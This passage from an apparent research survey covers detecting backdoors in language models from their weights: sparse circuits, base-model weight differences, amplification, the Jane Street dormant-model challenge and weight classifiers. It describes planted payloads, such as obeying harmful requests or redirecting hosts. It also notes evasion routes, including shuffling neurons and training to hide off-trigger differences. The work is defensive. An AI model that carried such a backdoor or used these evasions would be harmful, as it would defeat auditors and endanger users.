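Another approach is to train networks that have less room for interference. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The circuits that perform simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss.

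Most weights in a sparse model are zero, and a zero weight has no effect, whatever the input. An auditor can therefore rule out most direct connections for every possible trigger without testing any inputs, and has only a few left to check at each neuron.

Gao and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to trace circuits in such models without task-specific data. One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic about tracing it from the weights alone. Another circuit tracks nested lists. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and the components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217, so they think it would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

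The list circuit did, however, let Gao and colleagues predict how the model behaves on unusual inputs. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. They inferred that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list as if it were nested, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average and cause the opposite mistake. Both predictions were correct, and the attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that understanding a mechanism can reveal what it does outside the data used to find it. But the mechanism was in regular use, and they found it by running examples of the task.

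The choice of examples can also produce a misleading circuit. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) extracted circuits for choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two names, using only sentences with one male and one female name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong. Drori blames the extraction method and doesn't think the result counts against sparse training.

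Sparse training also has practical limits. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* recommends it as a simple way to be sure that a model has no interference weights, but Gao and colleagues report that some concepts are still spread over components that also do other things. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have also begun training sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, but they use ordinary text, which doesn't train the sparse copy to reproduce a dormant backdoor.

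### Understanding single weights over the whole training distribution

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether the nonzero weights in sparse models can be understood one at a time. They set a single weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text and recorded where its predictions changed. They then had a language model read the most affected passages and write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. For example, one weight matters at the words "import" and "from".

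To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applies. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss in this test, the description's recovery is

$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

A recovery of 1 means that the weight matters only where the description applies. A second test keeps the weight only where the description doesn't apply, and this should recover almost nothing. The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights passed on one new portion of text and how many passed reliably on ten.

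| Model | One portion | Ten portions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The study's conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the higher figures. The stricter test lowers all four but makes the sparse models' advantage clearer.

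The abstract describes the goal as understanding weights globally, "on the full training distribution". This limits the method's use to an auditor, who also needs to find connections that matter only on other inputs. If a weight never matters on the text, $L_\varnothing$ equals $L_0$ and the recovery is zero divided by zero. In practice, measurement noise makes the recovery unreliable even for weights that have a small effect. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech and has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim analysed the 20 with the largest effects and left out the other 66, whose effects were too small to measure on this text. Some of those 66 may respond to something the stories never contain.

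The text is also only a sample, and it doesn't always come from the model's training data. The Python model's training data is not public, so the researchers used a different collection of Python code. If someone had poisoned the original data, that collection would probably not contain the trigger. The researchers leave open whether their descriptions hold on other kinds of text.

A developer with the real training data is in a better position, because any poisoned examples in it would activate the backdoor. But the test averages the loss over all the text, which can hide a rare effect. If removing a weight raised the loss by 5 at one position in 10 million, the average would rise by 0.0000005, less than the 0.000001 that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat as noise. The developer would instead have to look for the largest change at any single position.

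## Comparing a model's weights with those of a trusted base model

All the methods described so far must separate a hidden mechanism from everything else in a model's weights. An auditor who also has the base model can remove most of the rest by subtracting the base model's weights, and a backdoor planted during fine-tuning must be in the remaining difference. Researchers have used weight differences mainly to recover a backdoor's effect, sometimes without knowing anything about the trigger.

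### Why subtraction helps

Suppose the two-switch network is a fine-tuned version of a base model in which neuron A already worked but all of neuron B's weights were zero. For the first matrix, subtraction gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The SVD of this difference has only one component, which reads both switches equally and writes only to B. In the SVD of the full matrix, the closest component is 13 degrees away from this one and also writes to A.

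Fine-tuning normally changes useful parts of a model too. If it had raised A's weight on the first switch by 0.5, the strongest direction of the difference would still be less than 4 degrees from B's and would write mostly to B. A larger change to A would mix the two more. Subtraction therefore works best when the backdoor accounts for much of the change.

Gradient descent gives some reason to expect this. When a matrix receives the activations $a$ at one position in the text, a step of plain gradient descent changes it by the rank-one matrix $-\eta\, g\, a^{\top}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Zhong and Raghunathan show that repeated steps on the same input also add up to a rank-one change, because every step contains the same $a$. Poisoned examples share a trigger and a payload, so their steps should partly align,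 while steps on varied ordinary examples point in many directions. The argument is only approximate, because real fine-tuning uses many inputs and an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately.

Measured differences vary a lot in how concentrated they are. In Bulut's full fine-tunes, the 16 strongest directions held 15% to 19% of the change, far more than the 2.5% they would hold if it were spread evenly over 640 directions. The change was much more concentrated in three far larger backdoored models from Jane Street. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a write-up by one of two friends who analysed them, reports that a single direction holds 60% to 83% of the change in one of the attention matrices.

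### Monitoring the directions that fine-tuning added

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses the weight difference to decide which activations to monitor. In each layer, it computes the SVD of the change in each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in attention and one in the MLP. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix's change, or 40 per layer.

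The fine-tuned model then processes ordinary conversations. At every token, WeightWatch measures the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each of the directions, and it records the lowest and highest value for each direction. It then flags any input that produces a value more than 0.01 outside the recorded range, and widens the range to include the new value. Because these are output directions, the monitor can detect when the fine-tuned part of a layer writes something unusual without identifying what in the prompt caused it.

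If $n-1$ ordinary inputs have set the range for one direction, the next ordinary input has a $1/n$ chance of being the new highest and a $1/n$ chance of being the new lowest. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers and the method skips the last three, so $t$ is 1,160. After 45,000 conversations, the upper bound is about 5%. The measured rates are below 1%, presumably because many directions reach their extremes on the same inputs and because of the 0.01 tolerance.

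Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama-2 7B that obey harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. The false-positive rates in the table are for ordinary chats.

| How the attacker trained the model | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One made-up word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
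| LoRA | Any one of three words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning (15 checkpoints) | One made-up word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning (15 checkpoints) | Two made-up words together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning (15 checkpoints) | Either of two made-up words | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback (5 models) | One secret string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

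Their summary gives a detection range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. They attribute that result to two of the three trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the chats used to set the ranges. But when they retrained the model with three made-up words, the share of flagged completions rose only to 69.7%. Common words can therefore explain little of the shortfall, although the retraining may have differed from the original in other ways.

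The monitor can react to a trigger before the backdoor fully works. In the full fine-tunes, the backdoors matured at around training step 250, but at step 100 the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt for models whose trigger was a single word or two words together.

A simpler monitor shows why the individual directions matter. It runs both models on each prompt and flags the prompt if their middle-layer activations differ by an unusually large amount. Among the five models with poisoned feedback, it caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two but only 12% to 52% in the other three. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts that contained no trigger. The same training had taught these models to refuse harmful requests, and the size of the difference alone is not enough to tell that change from the backdoor. In one of these models, a single direction in layer 4, only the twelfth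 strongest in its matrix, cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest, whether or not the request was harmful.

WeightWatch can also undo an effect of fine-tuning by removing the component of the activations that lies along a flagged direction before they reach the next layer. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge. With a loose setting that flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs, the model regained 77% of the accuracy it had lost on biology questions and 39% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. This is good evidence that some of the directions carry the changes made by fine-tuning. On another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, WeightWatch flagged 91% of relevant completions, but the same intervention failed to restore the facts, and in one answer the model named R. L. Stine as the author.

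### Labelling the directions before deployment

A monitor detects a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, but an auditor would rather know about the payload before then. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore also used the directions to find out what three public chat models had learned from fine-tuning. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected those that scored highest and lowest along each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise in at most ten words what these had in common.

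Some of the summaries matched the models' actual behaviour. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emojis, while OLMo 7B had one and Llama 3.1 8B had two. On 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and Midjourney content made up about 0.1% of a sample from it. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the same sample, but no OLMo direction got a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour.

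The data-coverage limit applies fully to this use. They state that the audit can find only behaviours present in the conversations, and that it cannot detect a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. The backdoor's direction would still be on the list, but GPT-5.1 would label it from whichever ordinary conversations scored highest on it. The monitor, by contrast, works best when the trigger is absent from the conversations used to set its ranges.

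### Reading the difference as words

Translating the weight difference into tokens requires no example conversations. Dar and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 models that they fine-tuned to classify sentiment. As Bulut recounts, sentiment words showed up in the changes to matrices that read from the residual stream, but not in the changes to those that write to it. This was discouraging for finding payloads, because a payload is something a model writes. Bulut got readable results from the matrices that write to the stream by checking what the changed weights do at particular tokens.

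Bulut's page has two tables of 40 rows each. The second one shows the redirect from ".test" to ".invalid" most clearly. These are three of its rows for one backdoored model, slightly simplified:

| Token | What the change raises most | Unusualness | Clean fine-tunes that raise the same token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "test" | "invalid" and four other forms of the word | 9.9 | 0 of 22 |
| "," | "<=" and other code symbols | 6.5 | 0 of 22 |
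| "Session" | "invalid", "corresponding", "return" | 6.1 | 0 of 22 |

The script produces the first row by feeding the embedding of "test" to the last layer's MLP twice, once with the base model's weights and once with the fine-tuned ones. It subtracts the first output from the second and scores the result against all 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary. The score of "invalid" is 9.0 standard deviations above the average, whereas the highest score for a random direction would be about 4.7 above.

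Gemma 3 uses the same matrix to read and write tokens, so the embedding of "test" stands in for the residual stream either when the model has just read "test" or when it is about to write it. The second interpretation fits the redirect.

The unusualness score of 9.9 compares 9.0 with the scores of "invalid" at the same place in 22 clean fine-tunes, in units of those scores' standard deviation. When Bulut compared the clean fine-tunes with one another, their top rows scored between 5.8 and 14.2, so a score of 9.9 alone would not identify the backdoor. A reader has to notice that the two words belong in the same place in a host name and that nobody asked for the change.

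The first table covers all layers but only the strongest directions of each change. In the same model, "invalid" is among the ten closest tokens to 20 of these directions, in layers 11 to 17. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the table can show that fine-tuning changed how the model writes "invalid", but not whether the word became more likely. The table is also less reliable, since the strongest directions showed both "test" and "invalid" in only ten of the 17 backdoored models that Bulut used for development.

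Using these pages, GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. Its detection rate fell with the share of poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, from 15 of 16 models at 22% to 14 of 15 at 11% and 11 of 16 at 4%. Bulut did not test lower shares, which a careful attacker might prefer. Six of the seven missed pages contained the word "invalid", but most showed it in only one or two rows. For the false alarms, GPT-6 Astra mostly cited rows in which an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", seemed to replace part of an address.

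The page might simply list words from the training data. To test this, Bulut fine-tuned hundreds of clean models on answers with just as many ".invalid" hosts, but only in tasks that asked for them. Two of the 736 resulting pages listed the word. Bulut's explanation is that the base model probably already wrote an ".invalid" host whenever a task asked for one, so fine-tuning had nothing to change. This result is good for auditors because it suggests that the page shows changes in behaviour more than vocabulary.

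### Where the page fails

The results get worse as the payload becomes less like the one Bulut designed the page for:

| Payload | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Additional request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| Callback address added to the URL | 2 of 8 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
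| Error check that no longer checks anything | 0 of 8 |

Another language model, gemini-4-argon, proposed the callback address and the disabled error check. These two are the fairest test because Bulut did not choose them, but 16 models are too few for a firm conclusion. The instructions also helped GPT-6 Astra with the main redirect by specifying that the fine-tuning should not change where requests go.

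The page failed completely on LoRA adapters because the 48 backdoored adapters changed only attention matrices. The last MLP was therefore the same as in the base model, and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for seven adapters, but this was not enough for GPT-6 Astra to flag them. Bulut notes that this result covers only one page and two adapter designs. A script that followed the change through the attention part might do better.

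Bulut's check that runs both models on the example tasks did not have this problem. It takes only twelve runs. With it, GPT-6 Astra identified 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters, and raised one false alarm on 160 separately trained clean models. The pair "test" and "invalid" topped the resulting list for 45 of the 47 full fine-tunes. Bulut therefore does not claim that reading the weights has any advantage over this check.

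An attacker could probably defeat the check by also training the model to match the base model's probabilities on prompts without the trigger. Such training might weaken the signal in the weights too, but nobody has tested this. The model's supplier might also be able to influence GPT-6 Astra's verdict, because the supplier controls the weights that determine what Astra reads on the weight page. Bulut did not test this.

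The 40 detections were mostly due to the information on the page. A short script that looks for a new word inside a host name also flagged 40 of the 47 models, although it raised 26 false alarms on the 320 clean ones. A statistical model trained on the page's numbers flagged 40 as well when Bulut adjusted its threshold to match GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate. The language model is more practical because it can read a plain description of what the owner ordered and needs no threshold. But not every language model is good enough. Gemini-4-argon flagged 42 of the 47, while an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters flagged none.

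In a small test on Gemma 3 1B, which is about four times as large, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. The row for "test" stood out about twice as much as in the smaller model, so even a simple threshold on the unusualness score separated the two groups. The result is encouraging, but we can't tell from 36 models of one family how the signal behaves in models as large as commercial systems.

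Bulut's earlier experiments suggest that the choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of reader. A language model received the weights and tools to analyse them. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 cases when the alternative was a clean fine-tune, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged models one at a time. A matching clean fine-tune shows what the same kind of fine-tuning looks like without the backdoor, which a base model cannot show. Auditors seldom have such a model, so Bulut substitutes clean fine-tunes that the auditor makes.

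### Making the difference larger

An auditor can also make a hidden effect visible by exaggerating the change and running the result. If $\Delta W$ is the weight difference, the exaggerated weights are

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta W.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Values above 1 push the model further in the direction fine-tuning moved it.

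The two-switch network shows why this can work without the trigger. Suppose B's bias was already −1.5 in the base model, and fine-tuning changed its input weights from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and its output weight from 0 to 10. With $\alpha = 2$, the network computes

$$\text{output} = x_1 + 20\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5).$$

Amplification loosens the condition for the effect, so the ordinary input (1, 0) now gives 11 instead of 1. A tester can see that something adds to the output, but might wrongly conclude that one switch is enough to trigger it in the real model.

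Amplification would fail if fine-tuning had also created the bias, moving it from 0 to −1.5, because $\alpha$ would then multiply the bias as well as the input weights. With one switch on, the sum would be $\alpha(1 - 1.5)$, which is negative for every positive $\alpha$, so B would stay inactive on ordinary inputs.

In 2025 Goodfire described a related method that amplifies the difference between two models' outputs instead of their weights. If $z$ stands for a model's scores for the next token, the exaggerated scores are

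$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{base}}).$$

Text generated from these scores shows rare effects of training more often, so a tester needs fewer samples to notice them. But the method can only enlarge a difference that already exists on a given prompt, and a mechanism that is completely dormant on that prompt creates no difference between the two sets of scores. Amplified weights can activate such a mechanism, as they did in the first version of neuron B.

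### The warm-up model in Jane Street's challenge

The best-known public test of these methods is Jane Street's Dormant LLM challenge, which began in February 2026. The firm released four language models with planted backdoors and asked the public to find the triggers. One was a warm-up model with about 7 billion parameters. The other three had 671 billion each, and participants could prompt them and read their activations through an online service Jane Street provided. Jane Street did not name the base models, but participants worked out that the warm-up was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the large ones were based on DeepSeek-V3.

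In the warm-up model, only the MLP matrices differed from the base, and a single direction dominated the change. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that when participants amplified this direction with a strength $\alpha$ of about 5, the model consistently produced "one point six one eight zero three", the golden ratio spelled out in English. Lower values gave this result less reliably, and a value of 10 gave gibberish. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports the same result from an empty chat template, which contained no prompt that could have suggested the answer.

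They then confirmed this without using the weights directly. Starting again from empty templates, they built up text from tokens that the fine-tuned model favoured much more than the base model did. Several of the highest-scoring texts also referred to the golden ratio.

Knowing the payload made the trigger easy to guess. The astrophysicist tried other famous constants and found that a request for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi produced the golden ratio. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another participant's account, summarises Jane Street's post-contest update. The intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often responded to any mention of pi. About 15 people found it. A real case would be harder, because an attacker could choose a payload unrelated to the trigger and would try to keep the trigger narrow.

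On this model, translating the weight difference into tokens gave the astrophysicist mostly junk, apart from the word "point" in the last few layers. That word is part of the payload, but nobody could have reconstructed the golden ratio from it.

### The three large models

Amplifying a model with 671 billion parameters requires expensive hardware, so the astrophysicist instead spent about a month studying the large models through prompts and activations, without success. On the last day of the contest, the astrophysicist computed the weight differences and found that fine-tuning had changed only three kinds of attention matrix.

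One of these reads the residual stream directly, so its input directions can be compared with token embeddings. To choose among the layers, the astrophysicist measured how similar their strongest directions were. In the first large model, the strongest directions in layers 3, 4 and 5 were similar, and the tokens closest to them contained "O" or ".O". Gemini, Google's language model, received a list of these tokens and soon proposed that the trigger was a grid.

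When the astrophysicist sent the model a three-by-three grid of the characters "O" and ".", the model played Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. It counted each cell's neighbours and printed a new grid, which is correct in both published examples. The second large model, given the same characters, said only that they looked like a diamond. Adding "Solve this:" before the grid stopped the first model from playing.

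In this case, the weight difference revealed part of the condition, but the effect appeared only when the model ran on a suitable prompt. The tokens were informative because the trigger repeated a few unusual ones. The same procedure failed on the other two models. In both, the strongest direction in the first layer pointed to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is part of every conversation.

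Jane Street confirmed the Game of Life trigger in an update summarised in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Three participants found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, but nobody fully identified the backdoor in the second or third.

### Convincing answers that were wrong

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports clear themes in the weight differences of three models. Directions in the first model's later layers pointed to words such as "renewable", "clean" and "energy", those in the second to "Riemann" and "theorems", and those in the third to "denied" and "refused". Based on amplifying selected matrices tenfold, the paper concludes that the payloads were endless repetitions of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF". A search program then found a string of tokens that triggered each payload.

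They also ran sensible controls. The search failed when they paired a model with another model's payload, and it found no reliable trigger for these payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3. Even so, their answer for the first model has nothing to do with the Game of Life. They were least sure of their answers for the first two models. They found the third most convincing because three methods pointed to the same theme, but by Jane Street's count that answer did not earn full credit either.

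The controls show that the repetitions were specific to the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning may well have caused them. But fine-tuning can have many unintended side effects, and amplification enlarges them all. Jane Street's update mentions other false leads, including German text from the third model. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* also presents the puzzle as solved, with the help of an automated pipeline for designing and running prompts. Jane Street trained the backdoors and knows the answers, so its count deserves more weight than any participant's claim.

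Testing behaviour without the weights produced equally persuasive mistakes. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the system prompt "Current year: 2025." made the first large model write an insecure password check. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and neither did putting the same sentence in the user's message. The behaviour was reproducible and looked very much like a backdoor, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. An auditor would reasonably report it anyway, because a customer cares about insecure code whether or not anyone intended it.

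### What the base model has to provide

All of these methods compare a model with its predecessor, so they depend on the predecessor being trustworthy. A backdoor that both models share cancels out, as Gaperon-8B's Latin trigger would. If DeepSeek-V3 had contained a hidden rule from its original training, no participant in Jane Street's challenge could have found it by subtraction. The developer of a new model has no earlier model to subtract, only a set of random initial weights. Subtracting an intermediate checkpoint would isolate the changes made later in training, but the checkpoint would itself need an audit.

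The two models' neurons also have to be in the same order. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an attacker could shuffle the fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions. If done consistently, the shuffle leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes subtracting the weights meaningless. It would also make the weight difference suspiciously large, so an auditor should notice and could try to restore the original order.

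Zhong and Raghunathan also tested their monitor without a base model. They took the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone and applied them to the five models trained on poisoned feedback, allowing false alarms on about 10% of ordinary inputs. The monitor still caught every triggered prompt in two models. In two others it caught fewer than half of the completions, and in the last it caught 7%, which is worse than flagging inputs at random at the same rate.

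## Detecting from the weights that something was planted

An auditor who can't work out what a backdoor does, or what triggers it, may still be able to tell that a model has one. That would be enough for a website that hosts models to hold back suspicious uploads for a closer look. Several groups have trained classifiers to detect backdoors from the weights alone. These classifiers don't need the trigger, but most are trained on other models already labelled as clean or backdoored.

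### How a weight classifier works

The auditor first collects or trains many clean and backdoored models. A script then reduces each model to a list of numbers, such as the largest weight, the average weight and the leading singular values of every matrix. A standard classifier, such as logistic regression, learns which combinations of these numbers go with a backdoor and then scores new models. In the two-switch network, the largest weight is 10 with neuron B and 1 without it, so that number alone could be enough to flag the network. But the auditor couldn't tell from it what B does or what triggers it.

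The usual measure of such a detector is the AUC, short for the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{backdoored}} > s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{backdoored}} = s_{\text{clean}}).$$

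An AUC of 1 means that every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector with an AUC of 1 can still fail in practice if the auditor doesn't know where to set one.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI that tested backdoor detectors over many rounds from 2020. In each round, teams developed detectors on labelled models, and evaluators then ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, give these results for one team's classifier, which used simple weight statistics and singular values:

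| Task of the models | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection (three rounds) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning (two rounds) | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 |

The method was also fast. In every round except object detection, it took less than an hour to score all the models.

Another classifier used individual weights as its input, usually after subtracting those of a reference model. It reached an AUC of 0.97 on the language round but only 0.52 on object detection, where the best detector of any kind reached 0.93. Models trained from different random starting weights are difficult for this approach because their neurons are not in the same order. Sorting the weights within each matrix by value raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. But on one group of image classifiers fine-tuned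 from pretrained models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, presumably because it discarded useful information about position.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available, and much less well on large, complex ones. In a test that kept the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection got worse as the models grew. Their explanation is that storing a backdoor in a small network requires large changes to some weights, while in a large network it can be spread over many tiny changes. Spare capacity also makes detection harder, since a network much larger than its task requires has many weights that can change without affecting ordinary performance.

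They also warn against reading too much into the trend. Larger models have more weight statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid overfitting, and some architectures show backdoors more clearly than others. The programme did not cover models above about 7 billion parameters.

### Backdoored adapters

LoRA adapters suit this approach because researchers can train hundreds of them with little compute. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Half of the poisoned adapters respond to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:".

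The classifier examines the change to four attention matrices in one late layer and computes five statistics for each. Three of them are the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, and the kurtosis of its entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. The other two measure how concentrated the change is. If $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$ are its singular values and $p_j = \sigma_j / \sum_k \sigma_k$, they are

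$$E = p_1, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

For a rank-16 adapter with equal singular values, $E$ is 1/16 and $H$ is about 2.77. If one direction accounts for nearly all of the change, $E$ is close to 1 and $H$ is close to 0.

The classifier made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters for each base model. It also worked when the payload, a word such as "HACKED", was hard to read from the weights. In the Llama adapters with 1% poisoned training examples, such words almost never appeared among the 20 tokens closest to the layer's strongest output direction, though they usually did at 5%.

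However, the test adapters had the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the training adapters. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%, which would mean thousands of false alarms on a site with 100,000 clean adapters.

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested what happens when the attack is new. Their classifier computes similar statistics separately for every attention head in every layer. They trained it on adapters for Llama-2 7B with one type of trigger and tested it on the same type and three others. The table gives the AUC:

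| Trigger in training | Inserted sentence | Rare words | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Rare words | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Sentence structure | 0.88 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Writing style | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Detection is nearly perfect when the training and test triggers match. Otherwise it ranges from nearly perfect to little better than guessing, and an auditor facing an unknown attack can't predict how accurate detection will be. All of these adapters were trained for the same news-classification task, so the table doesn't show how much harder detection is when the task is also unfamiliar.

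The method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also did badly on the same adapters. Even with matching triggers, its AUC was 0.45 for rare words, 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for writing style, so new attacks can't be the only problem. The collection provides only two of the four attention matrices the method was designed for, which may be part of the reason.

### From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

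Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reports a steep drop in detection between two Qwen 2.5 models. The adapters classify prompts as malicious or benign, and the poisoned ones label any prompt benign if it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". For each of the 196 matrices an adapter changes, Lelle computes the typical size of an entry in the change. The detector's score is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes.

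| | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Average rise in the score from poisoning (millionths) | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (millionths) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In the larger model, poisoning changes the score much less, and the random starting values of the adapter change it more. None of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on this model. The larger model also learns the backdoor from fewer examples. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on the 7B model and about 31% on the 1.5B model.

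The 0.65 is very uncertain because there are only four clean adapters. The poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of the 76 poisoned-clean pairs, and the standard error is about 0.14. The 7B group also includes six adapters with only three or five poisoned examples, whose backdoors seldom work, while the 1.5B group has none that weak. But the 7B adapters with 15 poisoned examples, whose backdoors do work, also overlap with the clean ones, so weak backdoors can't explain the whole drop.

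Model size can't be the whole explanation either. On Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than both Qwen models, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56. Four other statistics reached 1.00 there, but with only three clean and three poisoned adapters, a useless statistic has a one-in-ten chance of separating the groups perfectly. Using many more statistics, Pitzalis and colleagues got nearly perfect results on a 7B model when the attack was familiar. Bulut's signal became stronger as model size increased from 270 million to 1 billion parameters. Size may well weaken the traces of a backdoor, but these studies differ in too many other ways to show by how much.

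They also disagree about what the traces are. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the concentration of the change was a better sign of poisoning than its overall size. Lelle found the opposite, and most measures of concentration performed close to chance. A classifier may therefore be learning how a particular set of backdoors was made instead of a feature common to all backdoors.

Thresholds are even less portable. On the 1.5B model, Lelle's statistic had an AUC of 1.00 at each of ranks 8, 16 and 32. But the threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read an adapter's rank from its files, but would need example adapters of each rank to calibrate the threshold.

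### A language model trained to read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to avoid using backdoored examples. They trained a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to answer questions about tiny one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting embeddings. A learned linear map turns each row of the tiny model's matrices into a vector that the language model can process like a token. The language model then receives a question, such as whether the tiny model has dead neurons or a dominant pathway through its attention.

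The training set consisted of about 4,400 tiny models. Some were normal and others had one of ten deliberate defects, such as enlarged attention weights, added noise or neurons set to zero. None had a backdoor, and the language model, or oracle, learned 17 types of question about them. To test it, Kabra and colleagues combined its answers to 13 questions into one suspicion score for each of 50 clean and 50 backdoored models. The AUC was 0.93 when the trigger was always the first token, and 0.81 across four types of backdoor. This table compares the oracle with a hand-made statistic designed for triggers in the first position:

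| Backdoor | Hand-made statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, trained to keep known statistics normal | 0.80 | 0.82 |
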